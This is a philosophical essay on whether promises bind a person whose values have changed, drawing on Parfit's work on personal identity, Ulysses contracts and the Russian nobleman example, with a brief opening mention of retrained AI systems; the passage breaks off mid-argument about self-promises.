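# Whether promises bind a changed future self: personal identity, Ulysses contracts and retrained AI systems

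## Promises, personal identity and self-binding: the basic concepts

By making a promise, a person voluntarily takes on a new obligation to someone else. Some promises run for decades, and in that time people change, for example by losing a religion, leaving a political movement, or coming to think that a cause they once served does harm. Moral philosophers ask whether such a person must still keep her word. The question also arises in contract law and in medicine, where a patient may refuse a treatment he asked for in advance. It has lately come up for AI systems too, because a developer can train a model further after it has given users assurances, and this retraining may change what the model does and values.

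Suppose that at 25 Ana promises her brother Ben that for the rest of her life she will give a tenth of her income to the religious school their parents founded. At 50 she is mentally competent, but she has lost her faith and thinks the school does harm. Ben still counts on the money.

Ana has lost her faith and formed a low opinion of the school, and either change could have happened without the other. A believer who discovered that the school was hurting its pupils would also have a reason to stop paying, but she would have learned a new fact while her values stayed the same. Ana's case is harder because at 25 she could have looked at the same classrooms and approved.

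### What a promise does

Everyone has a duty not to injure other people, whether or not they ever agreed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts this with the duty to keep a promise, which only people who choose to promise take on, and which they owe only to the person they promised. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume found it so odd that a form of words could create a duty that he compared promising to transubstantiation. Philosophers agree more about the structure of this duty than about its source, which might be the speaker's own power to bind herself, a social practice, the expectations she raises, or a commitment the two parties share.

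The promisor makes a promise and the promisee receives it. The promisee has to accept the promise, or at least not refuse it. The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which nobody can force on an unwilling recipient. Once Ben has accepted, he has a claim to Ana's payments and a power over her obligation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this power as a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in that one matter. Ben may insist on the money, or he may tell Ana that she need not pay, which ends her obligation. Philosophers call this release.

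Only the promisee can release the promisor, and the promisee need not be the person who benefits. The school's head could send Ana's cheques back, which would make the promise impossible to keep, but only Ben can cancel it. If Ben died, nobody could. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gives the example of a promise made to someone, now dead, to help his children, and nothing can release the promisor from that.

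Crescente Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, pictures the standard account as a lock with a single key, which the promisee holds. On this account, a good reason to release the promisor does not itself release them. If paying has become a heavy burden for Ana, Ben may have strong reason to let her off and may act badly if he refuses, but she owes him the money until he releases her.

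Molina thinks that some obligations to other people can be ended by either party, and calls these commitments. The example is sexual fidelity between partners who have agreed on it. Paula owes John fidelity while the arrangement lasts, and wrongs him if she secretly breaks it, but she can end the obligation herself by telling him that she is ending it. Someone who thinks that only the person owed an obligation can end it could answer that Paula has only given John an overwhelming reason to release her. Molina thinks this is false to how Paula understands what she is doing, which seems right about most couples. If Ana and Ben had understood their arrangement in Paula's way, Ana could have ended it by giving notice when she lost the faith. But she made Ben a promise, so only he can release her.

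### One and the same person

Ben expects the money from Ana, and from nobody else, because she promised it. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, called identity "the foundation of all rights and obligations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, 2005). Yet people do say that someone like Ana is not the same person any more.

"Same" can mean exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity, or one and the same thing, which they call numerical identity. Two white billiard balls may be qualitatively identical, but they are numerically distinct. In Parfit's example, if one of them is painted red, it is no longer exactly like the ball it was yesterday, but it is still numerically the same ball. When Ana's friends call her a different person, they mean that her character has changed. Eric Olson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's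 *Personal Identity*, points out that such a remark presupposes a single person, since Ana must have existed earlier to have become different. So the remark does not release her from her promise. Parfit mentions a view on which some qualitative changes are so drastic that the original person ceases to exist, but losing a faith in middle life is not obviously that drastic.

Reductionists and non-reductionists disagree about what makes the woman of 50 numerically the same person as the woman of 25. Reductionists think that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological relations, such as having the same working brain or an unbroken chain of memories and other mental links. On their view, a list of all those facts would in principle leave nothing out, even if it never stated that one person had them. Non-reductionists think the list would be incomplete. Some of them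 believe in a soul, or some other entity that exists separately from the brain and its experiences. Others believe in no such entity but still hold that identity is a further fact, beyond the physical and psychological ones. Parfit reserves the name "Further Fact View" for this last position, but the difference matters little for promises, because on either version Ana's being the same person is a deep, additional fact.

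Parfit borrows a comparison from Hume to make reductionism seem less strange. France exists, but its existence involves nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Parfit thinks most people are reductionists about nations but not about themselves.

Reductionists disagree about imaginary cases. If a machine scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact copy on Mars, some think he has arrived, and others think he has died and been replaced by a replica. But they agree about actual lives. Ana has the same brain she had at 25 and an unbroken mental history since, so she is the same person and the promise is hers. How much it matters that she is the same person is still an open question. Parfit thinks it matters less than people suppose, and that a promise may therefore weaken as its maker changes.

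### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit's claim rests on a distinction between two psychological relations, connectedness and continuity. A person is connected to her earlier self by direct links, such as remembering what she did, carrying out an intention she formed, or still having a belief, desire or character trait. She is continuous with her earlier self if an overlapping chain of such links joins them.

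Reid gave the classic illustration as an objection to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who had tied identity to memory. A boy steals apples from an orchard. Later, as an officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the apples. As a retired general, he remembers the standard but has forgotten the apples. Memory links the general to the officer and the officer to the boy, but not the general directly to the boy. Reid concluded that on Locke's account the general both is and is not the boy. Later followers of Locke revised his account so that an overlapping chain of memories is enough to make the general continuous with the boy.

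In real lives the chain has far more than three links. Parfit requires enough direct connections over every day, and suggests a minimum of half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Almost anyone meets that easily, but small losses add up. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Ana loses 5 per cent of her remaining direct connections to herself at 25 each year. That loss is too gradual to come close to breaking the chain. After twenty-five years she is still psychologically continuous with her younger self, but only about 28 per cent of the original direct connections are left (0.95 multiplied by itself twenty-five times).

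Identity is transitive: if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Continuity is also transitive, but strong connectedness is not, as the example of the general shows, so Parfit does not use it to define personal identity. He can therefore hold that someone is the same person they were twenty years ago but is no longer strongly connected to that earlier self, as he believes is true of himself.

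Parfit's earlier paper *Later selves and moral principles* offers an analogy for how a yes-or-no fact can rest on something that has degrees. In one sense, a remote cousin is as much a relative as a mother is. But kinship can be close or distant, and people think they owe more to close relatives. Parfit suggests viewing the periods of a single life in the same way.

It also matters which psychological connections have been lost. Ana may clearly remember promising Ben, yet have lost every belief that led her to do so. Parfit says he would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him a very different and obnoxious character. By that ranking, Ana's clear memory does little to make up for her lost beliefs. Where connections have become weak, Parfit allows talk of an "earlier self" and a "later self". These phrases describe one human being before and after a marked psychological change, and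 leave open whether there are two persons. Parfit admits that they can be abused, as when a man who robbed a bank this morning blames the robbery on a past self.

### Promising another, promising oneself, and Ulysses contracts

Suppose that at 25 Ana had said nothing to Ben and had only promised herself to support the school for life. She would be both promisor and promisee. A promisee can release the promisor from a promise, so Ana could release herself whenever she liked, and it is hard to see how an obligation she can drop at will binds her. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that "he that can bind, can release", so a person bound only to himself is not bound.

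Marcus Singer turned this into an argument with three premises in the late 1950s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* recounts:

- If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against the first.
- Whoever has a right can give it up, and so release the person who has the duty.
- Nobody can release himself from an obligation.

Together these premises rule out duties to oneself. Singer accepted that result and took "I promised myself" to be an emphatic way of stating a resolution. Many Kantians deny that every duty comes with a right that somebody can waive, which preserves a duty of self-respect but gives less support to a duty to keep a promise to oneself to go running. Others reject the last premise. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, argues that self-release is possible, and *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021)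 proposes that it counts only when it is autonomous. By that standard, a smoker who lets herself off her resolution during a craving has probably not released herself, but Ana has if she has thought the matter through.

A promise to oneself is easy to confuse with a promise to someone else about oneself. If a woman promises a friend that she will stop wearing tacky hats, the obligation concerns only what she wears, but she owes it to the friend, and the friend can waive it.

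In a Ulysses contract, someone asks others to carry out her present decision and ignore any later attempt she makes to cancel it. The name comes from the hero of the *Odyssey*, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. Parfit gives an everyday example in which a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs.

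Ana could similarly have given Ben control of a bank account at 25 and made him promise to keep paying the school from it, even if she later told him to stop. The school would receive the same money, but Ben would now be the promisor and Ana the promisee. At 50 she would therefore have the power to release Ben from his promise, though she had asked him in advance not to let her use it. Enforcement would also differ. When Ana breaks an ordinary promise, Ben has a grievance but no money, whereas under a working Ulysses contract the money is paid whatever she now wants, and she is the one with a grievance.

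### Temptation, incapacity and a change of values

How much weight a later refusal deserves depends a good deal on its cause. The smoker who begs for a cigarette is acting on a passing temptation. Parfit says that addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, and he groups it with extreme stress, pain, and the extraordinary temptation Odysseus faced at the mast. A friend can withhold the cigarettes without thinking that a different person is begging for them. When the craving passes, the smoker will very likely agree with what he said before it began.

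Loss of capacity may be permanent. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to understand the choice she faces, or that she once made a decision about it, and she may never later endorse or reject what others did. It is then hard to say what authority her earlier decisions have over someone who can no longer make new ones.

Ana has neither problem. She understands what she promised and to whom, and her new outlook is settled. She has undergone value change, a lasting change in what someone cares about or believes is good. Parfit observes that most people believe a person whose judgement is unclouded can always release others from promises they made to her. On that view, Ana at 50 can call off the bank-account arrangement. Being of sound mind does not let her release herself from her promise to Ben, because she is not the promisee. It even counts slightly against her, since she cannot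 use confusion as an excuse.

The three conditions can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Ben, who perhaps still believes, may suspect that his sister is depressed or under somebody's influence, and that the real Ana would pay. Parfit allows that one way to resist a changed person's request is to take the change itself as evidence that he can no longer judge well. If used freely, this reasoning would let anyone treat disagreement as illness. It is also wrong in Ana's case, because she is thinking clearly, knows what she promised Ben, and believes that the money does harm.

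## Parfit's argument that a promise weakens as its maker changes

Ana at 50 is thinking clearly and Ben has not released her, so on the ordinary view she still owes him every payment. Parfit thinks that reductionism makes a different answer more plausible. Ana is now only weakly connected to the woman who made the promise, so she may owe less than she did, and perhaps nothing. He set out the argument in "Later Selves and Moral Principles" in 1973 and returned to it in section 110 of *Reasons and Persons*. It runs as follows:

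1. Being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological relations, and in nothing further.
2. One of these relations, connectedness, comes in degrees, and it may be weak between a person and her much earlier self.
3. When a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, people can plausibly give it less importance, and in extreme cases none.
4. So when little connects a promisor to the self who promised, it is plausible that the promise binds her less, or not at all.

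Parfit supports the third step with his comparison to kinship, since most people think they owe a very distant cousin nothing special.

Parfit makes a parallel claim about punishment. A man of ninety, who deserved his Nobel Peace Prize, confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve punishment. He compares him to a sane accomplice, who deserves less punishment the smaller his part in the crime, so the claim does not depend on mental illness. Parfit thinks this also helps justify statutes of limitations. Other reasons for locking someone up do not depend on how closely he is connected to his past self. If the old man were still violent, the public would need protection from him however little he resembled his younger self.

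### Binding one's later selves

Ana might have tried to block the argument in advance by telling Ben, "I, and all my later selves, shall pay." Parfit thinks it plausible to reply that she could bind only her present self, much as people can bind only themselves. But anyone can promise to help a friend's later selves, just as anyone can promise to help a friend's children. Parfit's well-known story of a young Russian idealist, which *Parfit and the Russians* discusses, is about a change in the person who received the promise.

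Parfit uses "present self" for the whole stretch of life to which the speaker has the strongest psychological connections, so a promise to pay next week still binds. The problem arises when a promise reaches beyond that stretch. Nobody can bind another person by promising, but even on a reductionist view, Ana at 50 is not a different person from her younger self. Saying that her younger self could not bind her treats weak connection as if it were non-identity, and whether weak connection has that moral significance is the question in dispute. In a note, Parfit separates a descriptive use of "past self", which implies only that connections have weakened, from an evaluative use, which also implies that the weakening matters morally. He says that the evaluative use would beg the question. So the remark about binding only one's present self restates the conclusion and gives little independent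 support for it.

### What Parfit does and does not claim

Parfit says that reductionism "supports" these claims, meaning only that they are more plausible than they would be if non-reductionism were true. He does not say in the 1973 paper that they are more plausible than their denials.

Reductionism does not entail that a promise weakens as its maker changes. Some people think that children inherit their parents' commitments. They can think the same about two periods of one life, so that Ana at 50 inherits a promise made by Ana at 25. But Parfit argues that most people do not think children inherit commitments, and that reductionists may be more inclined to think the same of later selves.

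Parfit also considers a much more sweeping claim, that if reductionism is true, no past promise binds anyone, because only a deep further fact of identity could carry an obligation forward. He calls this claim defensible and its denial equally defensible. A milder claim is that identity matters somewhat less in every case, even for a promise made yesterday, because it is less deep than people supposed. Parfit thinks this is less of a problem for promising than for desert, because promising is a human convention, and a convention may survive a change of view about the facts beneath it.

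There are also reasons to doubt that "less deep" implies "less important". Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, rejects the practical conclusions Parfit draws from reductionism. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, observes that nobody values the Mona Lisa less because it consists of pigments bound with oil on a poplar panel.

The principle about degrees also has a weakness, which Parfit partly conceded. In 1973 he assumed the principle without defending it. By 1984 the philosopher Shelly Kagan had objected to its use in a related argument about how much a person must care about her distant future. Someone might hold that connectedness is an exception, and that concern for one's future should stay the same even as connectedness falls. Citing the general principle against that view assumes the view is false. Parfit agreed and called his earlier argument bad.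 He argued instead that connectedness is one of the two reasons a person has to care about her future, so it cannot be irrational for her to care less when there is much less of it.

To repair the argument about promises in the same way, Parfit would have to show that connectedness is one of the reasons Ana owes Ben anything. He does not try to do this in Section 110, where he says it would be tedious to repeat his defence of the claims about desert. That defence relies heavily on the comparison with accomplices, but debts do not always work like guilt. When two people sign for a loan together, the lender can often demand the whole sum from either, however small a part that person played in the decision.

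In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, which defends Parfit against Kantian critics, Anomaly (2008) stresses that Parfit's claim about self-concern is only that people may scale their concern for their future to connectedness, not that they must. Such a permission is harder to make sense of for promises. Ana takes nothing from anyone else by caring less about her old age, but if she may discount what she owes Ben, he loses part of his claim without having agreed to it. Later in his own book, Parfit does put the point without mentioning permission, writing that reduced connectedness would "reduce both responsibility for past crimes, and obligations to fulfill past commitments".

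### How much less would Ana owe?

Parfit never specified how the strength of an obligation depends on the degree of connectedness. Suikkanen notes in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that Parfit went on defending his account of identity but did not mention the subject in *On What Matters*, his large later work on ethics. The possible rules give very different results, as some invented figures for Ana show.

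Suppose her connectedness to herself at 25 is 0.8 after five years and 0.3 after twenty-five, and her promise has a weight of 100 when she makes it. Under a proportional rule, the weight falls in proportion to connectedness. Under a threshold rule, it stays at 100 until connectedness drops below some level, here 0.5, and then falls to 0. A mixed rule keeps the weight at 100 down to 0.5 and reduces it proportionally after that.

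| Rule | Age 30, connectedness 0.8 | Age 50, connectedness 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 80 | 30 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Mixed | 100 | 60 |

Suppose Ana's reason not to fund a harmful school has a weight of 50. At age 30 she would have to keep paying under all three rules. At age 50 she could stop under the proportional and threshold rules, but not under the mixed rule.

Under the threshold rule, Ana would owe Ben everything at 38 and nothing at 39, because at the yearly loss of 5 per cent imagined earlier, her connectedness falls from about 0.51 to 0.49 between those ages. A proportional rule avoids this awkward jump, but Parfit rejects a similar rule for survival. He considers the idea that a future with half the usual connectedness would be half as good as ordinary survival, and calls it too crude because it ignores whether the lost features were good or bad. A person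 might gladly lose her laziness and her fear of flying. It is unclear how to apply that correction to promises, because Ana thinks that losing her faith was an improvement and Ben may think it was a disaster.

In *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, Palmer objects to the idea that a promise can gradually weaken. He asks what it would mean to be obliged only to a certain degree not to tell a secret he had promised to keep. Ana could pay 3 per cent of her income instead of the 10 she once owed, but a secret cannot be kept in part like that. The best answer is that the degree of obligation measures how strong the opposing reasons must be to outweigh the promise. People already think that a promise to meet for lunch is more easily outweighed than a promise to drive someone to hospital, and Palmer accepts that promises differ in strength. He denies that the same promise can lose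 strength merely because its maker has become less connected to her past self.

He also complains that on Parfit's view a promise begins to weaken as soon as someone makes it. At 5 per cent a year the loss is about a tenth of one per cent in the first week, which is too small to worry about. More seriously, he argues that people ask for a promise mainly to be sure of someone through changes of mind, since a person who stays as willing as she is today hardly needs binding. This overstates the case a little, because promises also guard against laziness, forgetfulness and better offers, none of which requires a change of character. But the objection is strong in Ana's case, because she promised for life and Ben could expect her to change over a lifetime. Parfit has a reply, since he notes that some people think only short-term promises carry moral weight, and says that reductionism makes their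 belief more plausible. On that view, no promise could have given Ben the lifelong assurance he was relying on.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew also gives weight to a person's earlier selves, but his question is how she should make a choice that she knows will change her values, such as adopting a child or emigrating. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, which describes the idea behind his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he argues that she should treat herself as a collective of selves with different values. In the book he has her choose by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves.

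Suppose that Ana rated the payments at +10 when she was 25 and rates them at −5 at 50. As an illustration, not Pettigrew's own rule, we can take a weighted average of the two ratings, leaving out her future selves for simplicity. Her present self gets a weight of 1, and her past self gets a weight equal to its connectedness with her present self. If that connectedness is 0.3, the average is (3 − 5) ÷ 1.3, or about −1.5, and she should stop paying. If it is 0.8, the average is (8 − 5) ÷ 1.8, or about +1.7, and she should continue.

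This looks like Parfit's scaling, but Ana's past self gets weight whether or not she promised anything. The average doesn't include Ben, so it would stay the same if he released Ana from her promise. Ana could therefore use Pettigrew's method to decide how far to respect her past values, but it would leave open what she owes her brother.

### Why connectedness and not continuity?

Ana at 50 is fully continuous with Ana at 25. If obligations depended only on continuity, hers would not have weakened, so Parfit's argument requires that they depend on connectedness.

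Parfit argues that psychological connectedness matters by imagining a future in which continuity survives but most of what people value does not. Suppose he learns that in two days he will remember only what happens to him tomorrow. The chain of memories from day to day would be unbroken, yet he would have lost his whole past, and most people would deeply regret that. Similarly, a person could gradually stop loving everyone she now loves without any break in continuity. Parfit concludes that connectedness and continuity both matter, and says he knows of no argument that one matters more.

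Even if this is right, it is not enough for the argument about promises. Suppose half the weight of Ana's promise depends on continuity and half on connectedness. At age 50 she has all of the continuity and three tenths of the connectedness, so the promise keeps 65 percent of its weight, and it can't fall below 50 percent while the chain of connections holds. To reach "none", Parfit would have to give connectedness all the weight or treat continuity as a matter of degree too. In 1973 he does say that continuity has degrees "in its nature", because it is made up of connections that have degrees. Steuwer shows that these degrees are hard to define. If the weakest link sets the degree, then St Paul, who changed sharply once on the road to Damascus, was less continuous than someone who went through many smaller, erratic changes and ended up just as different from her earlier self.

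Steuwer goes further and argues that continuity is the relation that primarily matters. He thinks Parfit's examples rely on "what matters" having two meanings. Almost everyone would go to great lengths to avoid developing Alzheimer's disease. But if someone learns that she will develop it and then be tortured, Steuwer sees no reason why she should dread the torture less because of the disease. Similarly, parents want their children to do well but do not stop loving them when they fail. People can therefore mind a change in advance without caring less about the person once it has happened, but Parfit's argument works only if that concern diminishes.

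Steuwer defends the moral importance of the boundaries between persons against Parfit's use of reductionism, and he mentions promises only in passing. Still, if an obligation depends on the same relation as concern for oneself, his argument implies that Ana's promise keeps its full strength.

Some evidence suggests that people do care more about their future selves when they feel more connected to them. Chicago Booth's *What Your Future Self Can Teach You* describes studies in which participants who rated two parts of their lives as more closely connected discounted later benefits less over that interval. The benefits included money and good days at work, whereas Steuwer's example is torture, and people may well discount a distant salary but still dread distant agony.

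Neither finding settles what anyone owes. The old Nobel laureate may dread prison as much as a young man would, but his dread has no bearing on whether he deserves to be there. This is the best reply to Steuwer, since desert and obligation could depend on connectedness even if fear depends on continuity. But it also weakens Parfit's argument, because his own case for connectedness consists of things a person would regret losing. Someone can treasure her memories and still think that she owes just as much after forgetting a debt. So Parfit needs a separate argument that obligations depend on connectedness, and his comparison with accomplices is the closest he comes to giving one.

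### Which links count?

Anomaly explains that Parfit calls connectedness "strong" when there are many connections, not when the connections are especially vivid, just as a rope is stronger when it has more strands. But if we simply count connections, Ana's belief in God matters no more than her belief that the 14 bus stops at the library.

*The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), a dissertation chapter that accepts most of Parfit's metaphysics, gives a fuller list of psychological connections: memories, intentions, dispositions, beliefs, abilities, desires, values and projects. It ranks memory lowest and ordinary beliefs just above it. A timid man with no interest in politics who acquired Winston Churchill's memories would still not be Churchill. A religion ranks much higher than an ordinary belief because it brings values, desires and emotional habits.

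The result depends heavily on how the links are weighted. Suppose Ana has kept 90 of 100 links and the ten she lost all belonged to her faith. By simple counting, her connectedness is 0.9. If each religious link counts ten times as much as any other, she has kept 90 out of a total of 190, and her connectedness is about 0.47. With the threshold at 0.5, she owes Ben everything under simple counting and nothing under the weighted count.

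Palmer sees no hope of a workable answer to the question of which psychological links matter to a promise. If every link counts, Ana owes Ben a little less because she has forgotten her school French, which is absurd. If only the links that led her to promise count, the promise weakens as her motives fade, and Ben loses his assurance just when he needs it.

A defender of Parfit could take a middle position and measure connectedness by broad moral character, leaving out the promisor's attitude to the promised act. That avoids both results but may not help Ana. If she is still honest, generous and devoted to her family, she remains closely connected to her younger self by this measure and owes Ben nearly as much as ever. Experiments can help show which traits ordinary people treat as central.

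### Changing on purpose

If a promise weakens as connectedness declines, its maker might be able to reduce her debt by changing herself. At 40, for example, Ana might find the payments a burden, cut off her old friends and take a drug that alters her character.

If a man blames this morning's bank robbery on a past self, Parfit answers that others may know he is insincere. Sincere talk of an earlier self, by contrast, expresses beliefs the speaker did not choose. This answer deals with people who pretend to have changed, but Ana in this story really does change.

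A better reply is that her promise already forbids the plan. Someone who promises to pay for life also takes on a duty not to sabotage the payments, and Ana breaks that duty at 40, when she is still fairly closely connected to the woman who promised. But by the scaling rule, the altered Ana also has little duty to make up for this breach to Ben, because she is only weakly connected to the Ana who cheated him.

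To close the gap, a defender needs a further principle, for example that a later self who benefits from a bargain takes on its debts. Similarly, a dead parent's debts are paid from the estate before the children inherit anything. The same principle helps with Palmer's most effective example. A rich investor stops a despairing artist from jumping off a bridge and makes his career, asking only that the artist help him if he ever needs it. Years later the artist is famous, the patron is destitute, and both have changed almost beyond recognition. It would be repugnant for the artist to refuse to help. A defender of Parfit can agree, because the artist still has the career he received in return for his promise. But Ben gave Ana nothing in exchange for her promise, so the principle does not apply to her.

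David Shoemaker, whose objection Steuwer discusses, gives a reason to think that deliberate change weakens the tie between earlier and later selves less than it seems to. When a person sets out to reform and succeeds, her reformed self has carried out her earlier intention, which links the two strongly. On this reasoning, Ana would remain closer to her earlier self after a planned transformation than after an accidental one. Steuwer replies that people often foresee a change without aiming at it. Someone may have a child for other reasons, knowing that parenthood will make her more responsible. A working-class student may go to university for the degree and expect to come out a different person. Ana, too, may have lost her faith through books and friends that she chose for their own sake.

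Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that values can shift through external forces, from within, or with no particular trigger. Captors might brainwash one Ana out of her religion, while another Ana reasons her way out. Both might be at 0.3, so the scaling rule gives them the same excuse. Many people would more readily excuse the brainwashed Ana, which suggests that how a change came about matters as well as its size. Parfit allows for this when he discusses desert, saying that most arguments would require knowing the nature and cause of a change of character. He does not say how the cause should affect the strength of a promise.

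*The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* proposes that people may mind losing connectedness less when the loss brings them closer to their ideal selves. The proposal is about self-concern, but if it were extended to promises, change towards the promisor's ideals would weaken the obligation less than change away from them. Ana's ideal at 25 was to be a lifelong believer, so her loss of faith would count in full. It would then be the change that most weakened her obligation to Ben, although at 25 it was the one she would most have wanted her promise to survive.

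## Who can release a promise when the person it was made to has changed

Suppose that by 50 Ben has also lost his faith, and he tells Ana to keep her money. Most people would say that her promise is over, because the man she made it to has released her. But if a promise can weaken as its maker changes, the power to cancel it might also weaken as its recipient changes, and Ben might no longer be able to release her.

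### The young Russian and his wife

Parfit explores this possibility in a story he calls the Nineteenth Century Russian. In several years, a young Russian will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only "his corrupted later self". She promises. In middle age, with his ideals gone, he asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

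The husband is the promisee, so on the standard account his wife is now free to consent. Parfit thinks she might plausibly believe she is still bound. It may seem to her that she has obligations to two different people, and that doing what her husband asks would betray the young man she married.

Parfit separates the Russian wife's case from those of the smoker and Odysseus, whose judgement is clouded, because her husband is thinking clearly and, Parfit supposes, she knows it. He also supposes that she shares the common view that a promisee of sound mind can always waive a promise, whatever its content. So her promise never to consent cannot by itself remove her husband's power to release her. Parfit compares a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The wife can therefore think she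 is still committed only if she thinks that, in some sense, she made her promise to somebody else. On this view, the young man's loss of his ideals was like a death, so he can no longer release her.

The word "corrupted" does not appear in Parfit's 1973 version of the story, and it reflects the young man's view of the change, which his older self might describe as growing up. The story could be reversed, so that a young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give the estate away, and later becomes a socialist. He might have lost just as many psychological connections to his younger self, but fewer readers would admire her for refusing him. Some of the original story's appeal probably comes from sympathy with the peasants.

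Parfit says that his point is partly about the wife's beliefs and emotions, since she loves the young man and not the middle-aged one. She could sincerely feel this even if her husband still has the power to release her. Marcus Singer, in an exchange that Muñoz recounts, suggested that after a promisee dies, someone else might be able to release the promisor. An heir can forgive a debt owed to a dead parent. So even if the husband is only the young man's successor, he may have inherited the power of release, just as a newly appointed general could order the retreat. The wife could reply that the young man warned her against this successor.

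The young man could have avoided this dispute. Muñoz also reports a suggestion by Daniel Kading, one of Singer's first critics, that a promisee can transfer the power of release to a third party. If the young man had transferred it to the peasants, or had asked his wife to make her promise to them, he would have had no power to release her in middle age. Whether he was still the same man would then not have affected her promise.

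### "You, and all of your later selves"

A promisor may be unable to bind her own later selves, but she can promise to help a friend's later selves. A friend who expects to change can therefore ask for a promise in the form Parfit suggests, "I shall help you, and all of your later selves".

This wording guarantees the help, but if later selves are like the friend's children, they benefit from the promise without being able to cancel it, because it was not made to them. Parfit similarly concludes that if a friend has changed much more than the promisor has, the promisor may regard herself as committed to the friend's earlier self, and so think that the friend can no longer waive the promise. A more careful wording would avoid this by making each later self a promisee with its own power to release the promisor. The young Russian, however, wanted his later self not to have that power.

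This result is hard to accept in the case of Ana and Ben, who have both lost their faith and don't want the school to have the money. If only Ben at 25 could release Ana, she would have to keep paying for the sake of someone nobody can consult. A reductionist can soften this by noting that Ana has changed too, and so owes less by Parfit's argument about the promisor. But the Russian's wife has presumably changed as well, so the same argument would weaken her promise too.

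### Beck's objections

In *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), Simon Beck accepts for the sake of argument that a promise binds only the self who makes it and that only the self who received it can cancel it. He then argues that Parfit applies these principles unevenly.

About twenty years pass between the wife's promise and her husband's request, and Parfit says that connectedness weakens considerably over that long. If she has become a new self, her promise no longer binds her. If she is merely less connected to the woman who promised, some of her obligation remains. But her husband also still has many of his memories, traits and projects, and she made her promise to the whole man, not only to the socialist in him. So he should keep some of his power to release her. Beck says nobody knows whether her remaining obligation and his remaining power cancel out.

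Suppose the husband and wife are each connected to their younger selves to degree 0.3, and her promise began with a weight of 100. If the promise's weight is proportional to her connectedness, it is now 30. If her husband can cancel only three tenths of that, 21 remains. But nobody has explained what it would mean to hold three tenths of a power to release someone, and the wife must either consent or refuse.

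Beck next objects that the Russian's wife may be unable to give the consent the document requires, since she is his wife only because of a promise. If she is a new self, her marriage vow no longer binds her, so she is not his wife. If only he has changed, his change counts as a death, which makes her his widow. Couples could make their vows to each other's later selves, but this would solve only half of the problem, because on Parfit's view neither could bind their own later selves.

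This criticism of Parfit goes too far. He says that such changes are like birth or death only in certain ways, and that only some of our principles apply to successive selves. Marriage is a legal status that lasts until the law ends it, however much the couple's characters change. But if the husband's change is not a death for the purposes of marriage, Parfit needs a reason to treat it as one for the purposes of release from the promise. The wife's feelings cannot provide that reason, since she might equally well feel widowed.

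Beck also argues that the young man is disposing of his later self's land. If one self cannot commit another, the young Russian can sign away only land that his current self would inherit, and the question of revoking the document would never arise. Beck describes this as a promise that binds another self, but the young man only signs a document, and his wife makes the only promise in the story. The objection still holds as a point about property, because people cannot normally give away what will belong to someone else.

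### Could the land be a gift already made?

A reductionist might reply that the document is a completed gift. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Promises*, Hobbes held that a person who has granted away a right must not hinder the recipient from enjoying it. A farmer who gives away his farm leaves his son no farm to inherit, but he does not bind his son by a promise. In the same way, the Russian's later self would find the land already gone, and no self would have made a promise on another's behalf.

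This works if the young man already owns the land, but he will inherit it only in several years. If he inherits at 28, while he is still a socialist, he gives away his own property, and his middle-aged self has no more complaint than the farmer's son. If he inherits at 45, after losing his ideals, the comparison with generations favours Beck. The later self is then like a grandson whose grandfather means to leave him a farm directly, and the grandson's father has no right to sign that farm away.

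The revocation clause causes a second problem. The couple can take the land back until the wife's power to consent lapses, so the young man has not finished giving it. An irrevocable gift of land he already held would answer Beck completely, but his wife would then have nothing to promise, and the example would no longer raise a question about release.

Parfit's remarks about imprudence make the young man's plan harder to defend. In *Reasons and Persons* he compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and cannot defend themselves. He discusses a boy who starts smoking, knowing that it may lead to a painful early death, and concludes that people ought not to do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Obligations to Oneself* reports that Paul Schofield uses the Russian as an example of someone who wrongs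 himself by restricting his own future choices. Losing an estate is a much smaller harm than a painful early death, and the peasants gain from it. Still, if the older man counts as somebody else when he tries to release his wife from her promise, he should also count as somebody else when the young man gives away his inheritance.

### Promises to oneself

The young Russian asked his wife for a promise instead of promising himself, because he could have released himself from his own promise at any time. In *The Importance of Self-Promises*, Connie Rosati describes the dilemma that self-promises are either impossible, as Singer thought, or seem to have little importance.

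Rosati answers the charge of impossibility by pointing out that Ben, too, can release Ana whenever he likes, yet nobody concludes that she owes him nothing until he does. So a woman who has promised herself something is under an obligation until she actually releases herself. Muñoz extends this answer to duties to oneself in general, and argues that Hobbes's principle that whoever can free himself is already free is not a truth of logic. In the notation of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, the principle becomes:

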